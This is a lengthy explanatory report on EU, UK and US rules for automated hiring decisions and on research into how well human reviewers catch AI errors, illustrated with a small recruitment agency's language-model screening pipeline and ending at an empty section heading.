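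The Court of Justice explained what that phrase means in case C-203/22, which involved Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check, even though her credit score was good. She took the matter to the Austrian data protection authority, and the dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice.

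The court ruled in February 2025 that a controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that a complicated formula is not an adequate explanation. The judges suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation.

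The agency could easily meet part of this duty by sending the applicant the extracted list, the scoring instruction, her score and the cut-off. She would see "one year" where she had written six and know what had gone wrong. The score of 58 is harder to explain, because nobody at the agency can inspect how the model arrived at it. Running the application again with six years of experience would be more informative than asking the model to justify the score, since a fluent justification written afterwards may have little to do with how the model produced it. If the score rose to 80, the agency would have the kind of explanation the court described.

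Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. A person who considers that a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for a clear account of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that the deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including recruitment tools. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and small firms aren't exempt. The high-risk classification starts to apply to recruitment in December 2027, so the applicant probably can't use the right before then.

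Unlike the GDPR's special rules on automated decisions, Article 86 does not require the decision to be *solely* automated. If a recruiter had considered the score and then rejected the applicant herself, the GDPR rules would not apply, but Article 86 would still entitle the applicant to an explanation.

### Where the proposal to amend Article 22 stands

The EU may relax Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to data law that is separate from the AI Act amendments already in force. The proposed wording allowed solely automated decisions under certain conditions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It also clarified that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

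The second change would help the agency a good deal, because it would matter less that a recruiter could read the applications in 100 hours. But the member states have been reluctant. In March 2026 EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) a first compromise text that dropped the changes to Article 22. By May some of those changes had returned. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, complains that the May version restored the "right not to be subject" and moved the point about contracts into a recital, which can guide interpretation but is not binding. In that recital, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a firm choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

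The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They cannot start talks until the European Parliament also has a position, and its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), citing the news site netzpolitik.org, expects Parliament to decide in February 2027. Any part of the text could still change before then, including anything on Article 22.

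The member states also want the Commission to report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies. The report might eventually lead to some relief, but for now the agency has to follow Article 22 as it has stood since 2018.

### Britain's change from prohibition to permission

The agency would have much more freedom to automate decisions if it were in London. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Firms may now make significant decisions by automated means without first qualifying for an exception, as long as they provide safeguards. The ICO described the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

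Article 22A contains the definitions. Article 22B keeps strict limits on decisions based wholly or partly on special category data, so a London agency would have the same problem with CVs that mention illnesses or trade unions. Under Article 22C, a firm must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention, and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to change some of these rules by regulation, including what counts as meaningful human involvement.

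The agency would also need an ordinary lawful basis for using the data. It could rely on "legitimate interests" if the applicants' interests do not outweigh its own. The ICO points out that the law does not allow automated decisions to rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of purposes approved in advance.

These rules apply to firms of any size, but a three-person business can realistically provide the safeguards. In the rejection email, it would tell the applicant that software made the decision and what information it used, and invite them to reply. A recruiter would have to read the replies and be free to change the outcome. If 40 people a month objected and each case took 15 minutes, this would take ten hours a month, compared with 100 for reading every application. A London agency that recruits people living in the EU may also have to follow the EU rules, so it could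 not always rely on the easier British ones.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

Under both regimes a good deal depends on whether a human was meaningfully involved. The UK statute leaves the term fairly open, and the ICO has filled it in with a list. The person should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
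- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data behind the decision.

A recruiter who sees only "58, reject" would fail the last test, because the missing five years are in the CV and not in the score. She might well fail the fourth too if nobody had told her about two-column PDFs. The owner can't count her work building the pipeline as human involvement. The ICO excludes design because it happens long before the software decides anything about a particular person. It also expects the firm to record how the human was involved.

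These tests apply to every decision. The ICO states that occasional spot-checks are not sufficient, because the unchecked decisions have no meaningful human involvement. The review must also happen before the firm applies the decision to the person.

The ICO published this guidance as a draft on 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the text was still a draft in June, so firms should treat the details as provisional. The central test is in the statute and does not depend on the guidance.

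On the same day, the ICO published a report on automated recruitment. It had spoken to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and many described their tools as support for human decisions. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO found that in practice the tools were making significant decisions about candidates, often without meaningful human involvement. Employers took part voluntarily, so the report can't show how common the problem is across the country. If anything, the volunteers were probably more confident than average about their compliance.

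The ICO also wants employers to tell candidates when they use automation, how accurate the tool is and how to challenge its decisions. A link to the vendor's privacy policy is not enough. Employers should monitor for bias, and will probably need a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks to people and how the firm will reduce them. The agency's owner has never measured her pipeline's accuracy on real applications, so she would have to estimate it before she could tell applicants.

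### American rules and small firms

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. A few states and cities have their own rules, which differ in how they treat business size and human involvement.

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules on automated decisionmaking technology, with duties that start on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions such as hiring. Human review puts a decision outside the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions are close to the ICO's list. Covered businesses must notify people before using the technology, explain its logic on request, and in many cases let them opt out or appeal to a human.

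The agency would probably be exempt from California's privacy law, which covers businesses with annual revenue above about 26.6 million dollars, those that buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, and those that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. The agency handles 24,000 applications a year, and its revenue is far below the first threshold. The last threshold is less clear, because employers pay the agency to introduce candidates, which could count as selling their data. But the law doesn't treat a disclosure as a sale if the person has asked for it, and people apply to recruitment agencies so that employers will see their details.

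A large Californian employer that hires through the agency would be covered by the state's privacy rules, and might well pass some of its duties to the agency by contract. California's anti-discrimination law also applies to employment agencies, and its regulations have specifically addressed automated hiring tools since October 2025. An agency too small to be covered by the privacy rules can still be liable if its scores discriminate.

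New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, has no exemption for small businesses. It applies to employers and employment agencies that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs in the city. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before they use it, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the law doesn't require the business to provide one.

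Under the city's test, a tool is covered if the firm relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The agency relies on the score alone, so its tool is covered. Having a colleague approve each rejection would not change that unless she also considered something other than the score.

Colorado passed the most ambitious of these laws in 2024 but repeatedly delayed it. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions, including those about jobs. Businesses will have to tell people that they use such technology and explain adverse outcomes. They will also have to let people correct wrong data and ask for human reconsideration, as far as is commercially reasonable.

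The 2024 act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from running a risk management programme and assessing the system's impact every year, but not from notifying people or offering an appeal. The new law removes the risk management and assessment duties for everybody, so a small business would gain much less from a size exemption. The agency should assume that Colorado's rules will cover it if it recruits there.

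| Rule | Does it cover a three-person agency? | What takes a decision outside it |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Meaningful human involvement in that decision |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes | Meaningful human involvement in that decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, probably from December 2027 | Not basing the decision on a high-risk system's output |
| California privacy rules | Probably not | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses the case and can change the result |
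| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes | Giving the score no more weight than other criteria and not letting it overrule them |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Probably, from January 2027 | Technology that doesn't materially influence the decision |

### Review before, on request or afterwards

A recruiter at the agency could look at an application before the reply goes out, after the applicant objects, or weeks later as part of a sample. She might do the same work each time, but the legal effect is different.

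Only a human review before the decision can stop it from being solely automated. The law applies to each decision separately, so the recruiter can do this for some of the 2,000 applications without reviewing them all. If she had read every application within ten points of the cut-off, a person would have decided on the warehouse applicant, who scored 58, and might have noticed the missing years. Someone who scored 40 because of the same fault would still have received a solely automated rejection, and the agency would still have needed an exception or safeguards for that person.

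A decision made without human involvement still counts as one if a person later reconsiders it on request. In the EU, offering reconsideration is one of the conditions for using the contract or consent exception, and in Britain it is one of the safeguards that make the decision lawful. Reconsideration can correct an individual case, but only if the person suspects a mistake and writes to ask for it, and the applicant had little reason to do either.

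Sampling afterwards does neither of these things. If the recruiter checks 100 of last month's 2,000 applications, all 2,000 decisions remain solely automated, including the 100 she checked, because the rejections had already gone out. Even if she had checked a random 100 before the replies were sent, the other 1,900 decisions would still be solely automated. The agency therefore can't describe its pipeline as human-reviewed if it checks only a sample, however well chosen.

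Sampling still has some legal value. Recital 71 of the GDPR calls for measures to correct inaccuracies and reduce the risk of errors in profiling, and the ICO, in its draft, expects firms to have ways of finding quality problems. A record of monthly samples would help the agency show that it had taken these duties seriously and give the owner a measured accuracy figure for applicants. It could also count towards the monitoring that the AI Act will require of deployers. It is less clear what the agency should do when it finds a wrong rejection, but leaving one in place once a recruiter knew about it would be hard to defend.

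### The incentive to add a token reviewer

Rules that depend on human involvement give firms a reason to claim it. Suppose the agency's owner asks a colleague to approve every decision, and the colleague spends five seconds on each, or less than three hours a month in total. Unless someone checks closely, the agency can say that a person makes its decisions and stop offering applicants the right to contest them before a human. A competitor that admits no person reviews its decisions has to find an exception in the EU or provide the safeguards in Britain. Applicants are worse off at the first agency, because they get neither a real review nor the right to ask for one.

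Legally this doesn't work, because a token review doesn't count as human review, so the first agency is breaking the law. Under *OQ v Land Hessen*, too, a score that a person follows almost every time can itself be the decision. But it is hard to prove that a review is token. A high rate of agreement is not enough, because by the earlier estimate about 50 of the agency's 2,000 monthly decisions are wrong, so even a perfect reviewer would agree with the software 97.5% of the time. A regulator would have to find out how long the reviewer spent on each case, whether she opened the CV and whether she had ever changed a result. It is unlikely to do this at a three-person firm unless someone complains, and applicants who believe that a person read their CV have less reason to complain.

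The ICO's findings suggest that firms misdescribe their tools in this way, although many may believe that a recruiter who glances at a ranking is making the decision. That mistake is easy to make when a vendor sells its product as "decision support".

Firms have the strongest incentive to hide automation where admitting it would hurt them most. In the EU, an honest firm may find that it has no lawful way to continue, which gives it a powerful reason to claim that a person reviews its decisions. Under the British rules, the same firm needs a clear email and perhaps ten hours of work a month, so honesty is much easier. On this point, the British approach seems better suited to very small firms. Its weakness is that wrongly rejected people get help only if they ask, whereas the EU's prohibition is meant to protect those who never would.

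Another way to remove the incentive is to give people rights that don't depend on whether a human was involved. Article 86 of the AI Act does this for explanations, and the Act's duty to tell applicants about high-risk systems also applies when the software only assists a recruiter. This means that a firm whose recruiters read every CV carefully must also explain its software, but the burden seems small, since such a firm should find the explanation easy to write. Neither right gives a wrongly rejected applicant a second decision. Her right to one still comes from the GDPR and depends on whether someone at the agency was really paying attention.

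## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

The recruitment agency could ask one of its recruiters to read every application and approve every reply before the software sends it. This would take her 100 hours a month and would help applicants only if she caught the wrong decisions and left the right ones alone. Psychologists have studied this kind of task for decades, first with pilots and machine operators and more recently with doctors who use AI. Reviewers catch some errors, miss many others and sometimes add new ones.

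### Following wrong advice and missing what isn't flagged

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, in which they act on the software's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem because the software gave no warning. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which tests whether AI models over-trust other software in a similar way, takes both terms from research on people. The recruiter makes an error of commission if she approves a mistaken rejection because the screen shows a score of 58. If she never opens an application with a garbled CV because the software didn't mark it as doubtful, she makes an error of omission.

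The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier demonstrated both errors in flight simulations in the 1990s. Volunteers monitored the instruments of a simulated aircraft, some with an automated aid that was reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and followed its wrong instructions when accurate instruments contradicted it. Skitka and her co-authors concluded that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or use all the information they already have. *Black Box Warning* quotes them in a discussion of AI in medicine.

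In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained over-reliance on automation mainly by how people divide their attention. People are especially likely to skip their own check when they have a lot else to think about, as they often do in a three-person firm where the recruiter who reviews applications also answers the phone.

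The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools but varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers, who could earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. The other four all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. An experienced recruiter might therefore do better than the more alarming results suggest.

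### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Attention fades when there is little to find. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a dial for occasional irregular movements, and they noticed fewer of them after the first half hour. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the modern example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job that can be so uneventful that even a conscientious person's mind wanders.

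Reliable software makes this worse. When a system is nearly always right, it is rational to focus on something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, people check even less, which Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". At the agency, nothing would seem to go wrong for a very long time, because hardly anyone would notice a wrong rejection.

Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. If 2% of the pipeline's decisions are wrong, the recruiter will read for two and a half hours, on average, to reach one error. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right 98% of the time, so approval is the best guess whenever a case is unclear. In simulated baggage screening, psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of weapons when weapons are rare. The recruiter would also get little practice at recognising errors and would seldom learn which ones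 she had missed.

A reviewer's detection rate, the share of wrong outputs they recognise as wrong, is not fixed. It probably falls as the software improves, and it could be lowest when it matters most. In the week after a model update, for example, a recruiter who has seen only good output for months might suddenly receive a batch of CVs that the software has misread.

### Doctors reading scans with AI

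In one experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee MRI scans. Each read the scans once with an AI diagnosis and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. They still made 290 errors with its help. In 132 of these (45.5%), the AI's diagnosis was wrong and the clinician had read the same scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed those errors to automation bias. They interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and none thought the AI had misled them.

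The 45.5% figure is less alarming than it sounds because it is a share of a much smaller number of errors. The AI corrected 833 diagnoses and introduced errors into 132. The detection rate, which can be calculated from the published breakdown, is a better measure of oversight. The AI was wrong in about 9.1% of readings, and clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in 67% of those. When the AI was right, they gave a wrong diagnosis less than 1% of the time.

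The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

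It is hard to say why the results differ so much. The clinicians who read knee scans had seen examples of the AI's mistakes beforehand, and the screen showed how reliable each diagnosis was likely to be. The radiologists first saw ten correct ratings in a row. But the tasks also differed, and a tool that is wrong in 30% of cases is much less reliable than a hospital would normally accept.

Experience helped in both experiments, and also in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, where doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections. Wrong advice misled the students most easily, and only doctors with at least 11 years of experience showed no overall automation bias. The agency's reviewer should therefore be the person who knows recruitment best, even if someone else understands the software better.

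### Doctors checking a language model

The agency's pipeline runs on a language model, which can produce a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. Many researchers suspect that this fluency makes errors more convincing, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly. Recent trials measure how well doctors cope when a language model is wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial run in Pakistan in summer 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were given the model's normal advice. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. The doctors given normal advice scored 84.9% for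 diagnostic reasoning, and those given the advice with errors scored 73.3%.

Only half of the second group's cases contained errors, so the effect of a single wrong recommendation was probably about twice the gap between the averages, or more than 20 percentage points. Twenty hours of training was not enough to prevent this effect, but the trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training helped.

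A 2026 cardiology trial had more encouraging results. General cardiologists used AMIE, a medical language model, to assess patients with complex heart conditions, and reported clinically significant made-up details in 6.5% of its answers. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that they identified most of these details, and that assessments by cardiologists with the model contained fewer errors overall. The cardiologists were checking claims about heart scans and other test results within their own specialty. One made-up detail was a feature of the heart muscle that the scan report did not mention. Similarly, a recruiter should be able to find an error in "one year as a supervisor" if she has the CV in front of her.

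### Recruiters and biased recommendations

Bias is harder to spot than a wrong number because each decision can look reasonable by itself. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people chose between job candidates with advice from a racially biased AI. Participants picked the candidates the AI favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates.

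The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest of these experiments, with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times. A third had no AI, a third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that took both into account and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

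The warning made no visible difference. Participants followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as much as the fair one. Those who worked without AI somewhat favoured women, while those who used the fair AI showed no preference and those who used the generic AI favoured men.

Participants often overrode the AI, though. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to follow a machine "algorithm aversion". Participants also overrode the AI when it had not discriminated, and some participants used overrides to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred.

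The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The hiring task was artificial, because the "applicants" had spent five minutes adding up numbers and the participants saw six characteristics instead of a CV.

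*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that review can reduce bias in recruitment. On the paper's measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer, an AI's recommended candidates scored at most 0.699. The candidates recruiters selected from those recommendations scored 0.791, and those they found by searching manually scored 0.813. Review therefore removed much of the difference between the AI's recommendations and the recruiters' manual searches, which weren't perfectly fair either.

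### The error left after review

Whether review is worthwhile depends partly on the pipeline's error rate, *e*, and the reviewer's detection rate, *d*. For simplicity, suppose that she corrects every error she recognises. It also depends on her wrongful override rate, *f*, which is the share of *correct* outputs that she changes to wrong ones. The share still wrong after she has reviewed everything is:

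e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. To take some illustrative values, let the pipeline be wrong in 2% of cases, and let the recruiter catch 60% of the errors and spoil 1% of the correct decisions:

0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0080 + 0.0098 = 0.0178

Full review barely helps, reducing the error rate from 2% to 1.78%. Of the agency's 2,000 monthly decisions, 40 are wrong before review. The recruiter corrects 24 of them and misses 16, but she also makes about 20 of the 1,960 correct ones wrong, which leaves about 36 errors. Her review takes 100 hours and reduces the total by four or five. At 20 euros an hour, each error avoided costs roughly 450 euros.

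Nobody has measured these rates at a firm like the agency, and the result changes a lot with the values:

| Error rate *e* | Detection rate *d* | Wrongful override rate *f* | Error left | Wrong decisions per 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 1.78% | 40 → 36 |
| 2% | 40% | 1% | 2.18% | 40 → 44 |
| 2% | 90% | 1% | 1.18% | 40 → 24 |
| 2% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.90% | 40 → 18 |
| 10% | 60% | 1% | 4.90% | 200 → 98 |
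| 0.5% | 60% | 1% | 1.20% | 10 → 24 |

Review reduces the number of errors only if *d*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. When 2% of outputs are wrong, the recruiter must be more than 49 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a correct one. This threshold falls to nine times at an error rate of 10% and rises to 199 times at 0.5%. Review therefore helps most when the software is poor. If the software is very good, the same recruiter with the same habits can more than double the number of errors, even before allowing for the likely fall in her detection rate.

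The table also shows that avoiding bad overrides can matter more than finding more errors. Cutting *f* from 1% to 0.1% helps more than raising *d* from 60% to 90%, because correct decisions far outnumber errors. The recruiter could lower *f* by changing a decision only when she can point to a specific mistake, such as a missing job. If her overrides are unrelated to whether the software is wrong, *d* equals *f*, and review adds errors whenever the software is right more than half the time. Frequent overrides, like those in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, carry this risk.

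In the knee scan data, the AI alone was wrong in 9.1% of cases. Clinicians caught 67% of those errors and wrongly overrode about 0.7% of the AI's correct answers, which left an error rate of 3.6%. The clinicians alone were wrong in 12.8% of cases, so together they and the AI did far better than either did alone. The clinicians were specialists or orthopaedic doctors looking at the same images as the AI, and the AI made enough errors to be worth checking.

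The formula leaves out two things that matter to the agency. The first is how serious each error is. A wrongful rejection can keep someone from getting a job, while an unnecessary interview takes perhaps an hour of an employer's time. If the recruiter reads only the rejections and can only change them to interviews, she can correct wrongful rejections, and the only errors she can introduce are unnecessary interviews. Review could then be worthwhile even if the total number of errors hardly changed.

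Second, the detection rate is an average across different kinds of fault. If the recruiter's screen shows the extracted skills list but not the original CV, she cannot notice that the software lost five years of the warehouse applicant's experience, so her detection rate for that fault is zero however careful she is.

### Whether people and AI do better together

The knee scan result is better than what researchers usually find. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) conducted a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) report in *Humanwashing* that people and AI together performed significantly worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combinations showed gains in tasks that involved creating something and losses in tasks that involved a decision. They tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people,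 and better than either alone when it was not.

A randomised trial from the same year shows how this can happen. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the trial, in which 50 doctors worked through written cases, half of them with access to a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with access could have scored much higher by following the model, but they evidently did not know when to trust it.

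The meta-analysis sets a demanding standard because it compares each combination of person and AI with whichever did better alone. The agency only needs to know whether its pipeline does better with a reviewer than without one. Review will probably help if the recruiter judges CVs better than the software does, but it may do harm if she judges them worse, except where she can see a plain factual mistake. The owner does not know whether the recruiter or the software is better, because she has never compared them.

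### What an effective reviewer needs

The legal rules say that a reviewer must have authority and competence. Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy, provide a more complete test. They assume that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person is effective at it if and only if four conditions hold:

- causal power, meaning that the person can really affect the system or its results
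- epistemic access, meaning that the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what to do about it
- self-control, meaning that the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through
- fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting aim that gets in the way.

Each condition is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the stakes. On the account of moral responsibility that Sterz and colleagues use, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, so they summarise an effective overseer as someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions.

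The agency's owner has plenty of causal power over the pipeline, since she can change the cut-off, rewrite the scoring instruction or switch everything off. But she could not stop the rejection that went out at 11:02 on Sunday night, because the software sent it as soon as it was written. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence. A stop button that she could press on Monday morning would be a pseudo-option for anyone rejected over the weekend.

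She fails the second condition most clearly. She understands how the five calls fit together, which many reviewers would not, but she did not know the applicant existed. She doesn't know how often the first call garbles a CV, because she has never checked. Alerting her to every score would not solve this unless she could also see the CV.

On the third condition, the owner wasn't watching the screen because she was at home, not because she lacked willpower. If she read all 2,000 applications herself, she would add 100 hours of repetitive work a month to running a business. Sterz and colleagues count both exhaustion and dull, badly designed jobs as threats to self-control.

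The fourth condition is harder to judge. The owner doesn't want to reject good candidates, and her reputation depends on finding them. But she built the pipeline to save time, and every hour of review reduces that saving. Employers pay her for the people she sends them, and she isn't charged for wrongly rejecting others. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a human resources manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. A larger company could give the two jobs to different people. The agency could have a recruiter who didn't build the software review its decisions, but that recruiter would still work for the owner.

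The first two conditions also seem to affect each other. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those with no meaningful choice about what to do felt less connected to the crash and felt they knew less about the situation. Similarly, a recruiter who can't change anything may soon stop trying to understand the situation.

### How a reviewer can make a bad system look safe

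*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the best-known case against relying on human reviewers. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. These policies assumed that people can do this, but most of the research suggested that people can't do it reliably.

Green also argues that a rule requiring human oversight can do harm if the oversight doesn't work, because it lets an organisation adopt a faulty system that might otherwise have met more resistance. Having a reviewer creates a false sense of security, and the organisation and its software supplier can shift the blame to the reviewer when something goes wrong.

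The formula shows how this could happen at the agency. If the pipeline were wrong in 10% of cases, a recruiter who caught 60% of the errors and wrongly changed 1% of the correct decisions would still leave 98 people a month with the wrong decision. The agency could truthfully tell applicants that a person reviews every decision, and most would probably take this to mean the decisions were reliable.

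Green's first point, that people are poor at oversight, now looks too sweeping. In two more recent studies, clinicians reading knee scans and cardiologists checking a language model both caught most of the errors. But Green's second point holds even if reviewers can do the job well, as long as a rule requires a reviewer without checking how many errors the reviewer catches. This applies to private firms as well, and Green says that much of the analysis extends beyond government.

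Wilson and colleagues call advertising such oversight "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They suggest asking what effect the person has on the decisions and whether there is evidence of that effect. These questions are more useful than asking whether there is a "human in the loop", because a reviewer who approves everything is also in the loop.

Reviewers often resort to token review because they have too much work, not because they want to deceive anyone. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave workshop participants 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some reviewers avoid the work altogether. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost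 their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

A fast review can still be useful. The clinicians with AI help spent an average of 9.4 seconds on each knee scan, but everything they needed was on the screen and they knew what a torn ligament looks like. The recruiter would have to compare a CV with a list of skills and then with a job description, so in five seconds she would almost certainly check very little.

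### Which improvements have evidence behind them

The usual reply to Green is that organisations can improve oversight. Researchers have tested some of the proposed methods much more thoroughly than others.

**Training** probably helps but is not enough. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors during training got better at noticing them later. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work in which doctors seemed to benefit more from a language model if they also had training in AI. But the doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still followed bad advice. For the agency, an hour looking at CVs the system misread might be more useful than a general course on AI.

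**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** has better support. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which this reduced over-reliance, and Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for a while before deciding partly counters the influence of the machine's answer. However, people like such systems less, and a recruiter who judges each CV first does the work the software was supposed to save. The agency could therefore use this method only for applications near the cut-off or for a sample.

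Accountability could make reviewers more or less likely to catch errors. People who have to explain their decisions may pay more attention. But if they have to write a report only when they override the software, approving its answer becomes the easy choice. Sterz and colleagues treat these effects largely as hypotheses. A recruiter who has to give a reason for each of the software's decisions she changes should also have to explain some of those she approves.

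The evidence for **better interfaces** is mixed. Explanations, the most popular of several ideas, do not reliably help. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that they sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

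*Trusting the Tool* cites research that found explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check compared with doing the task from scratch. For the warehouse applicant, a screen could show "one year as a supervisor" next to the relevant lines of her CV, so that the recruiter could see the mistake at a glance. A paragraph on why she deserved 58 would not make the score that easy to check.

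Another idea is to hide the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. In the knee scan study, the researchers estimated that this would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%. They calculated the figure from the clinicians' earlier answers and did not test the method on people. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* also reports better results from withholding weak predictions, but its decision-makers were simulated.

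In a related method, the software produces a set of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the software acts alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. Sterz and colleagues cite a study in which people made more accurate decisions on certain tasks when they had to choose from such a set. The method could suit the agency, because the recruiter would spend her time on the uncertain cases. It would not have helped the warehouse applicant if the software had been confident about the wrong number of years.

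The Parliament Magazine article calls for organisations to test their oversight instead of assuming that it works. A small firm could do this quite cheaply. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. If the agency kept the same three records for some of its applications, it could see when the software had corrected the recruiter and when it had misled her. It could also add a few applications with known faults to her queue and count how many she found. The count would probably overstate her ability to catch real faults a little, because planted faults are more common than real ones and she might be expecting them.

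### No evidence from micro-businesses

None of these studies examined a micro-business. Many tested doctors, some of whom worked on written cases instead of real patients. The Joint Research Centre's experiment comes closest to the agency's work, but 88% of its participants worked for companies with more than 50 employees. The researchers did not report separate results for participants from very small firms.

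A reviewer in a three-person firm could do better or worse than these participants. She may know every employer personally and understand what a warehouse supervisor does. If she helped build the pipeline, she may know where it tends to fail, or trust it too much because it is her own work. She has no second reader to catch what she misses and perhaps nobody to take over when she gets tired. The agency can't find its own detection rate in the published research and would have to measure it.

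## Reviewing a sample instead of every output

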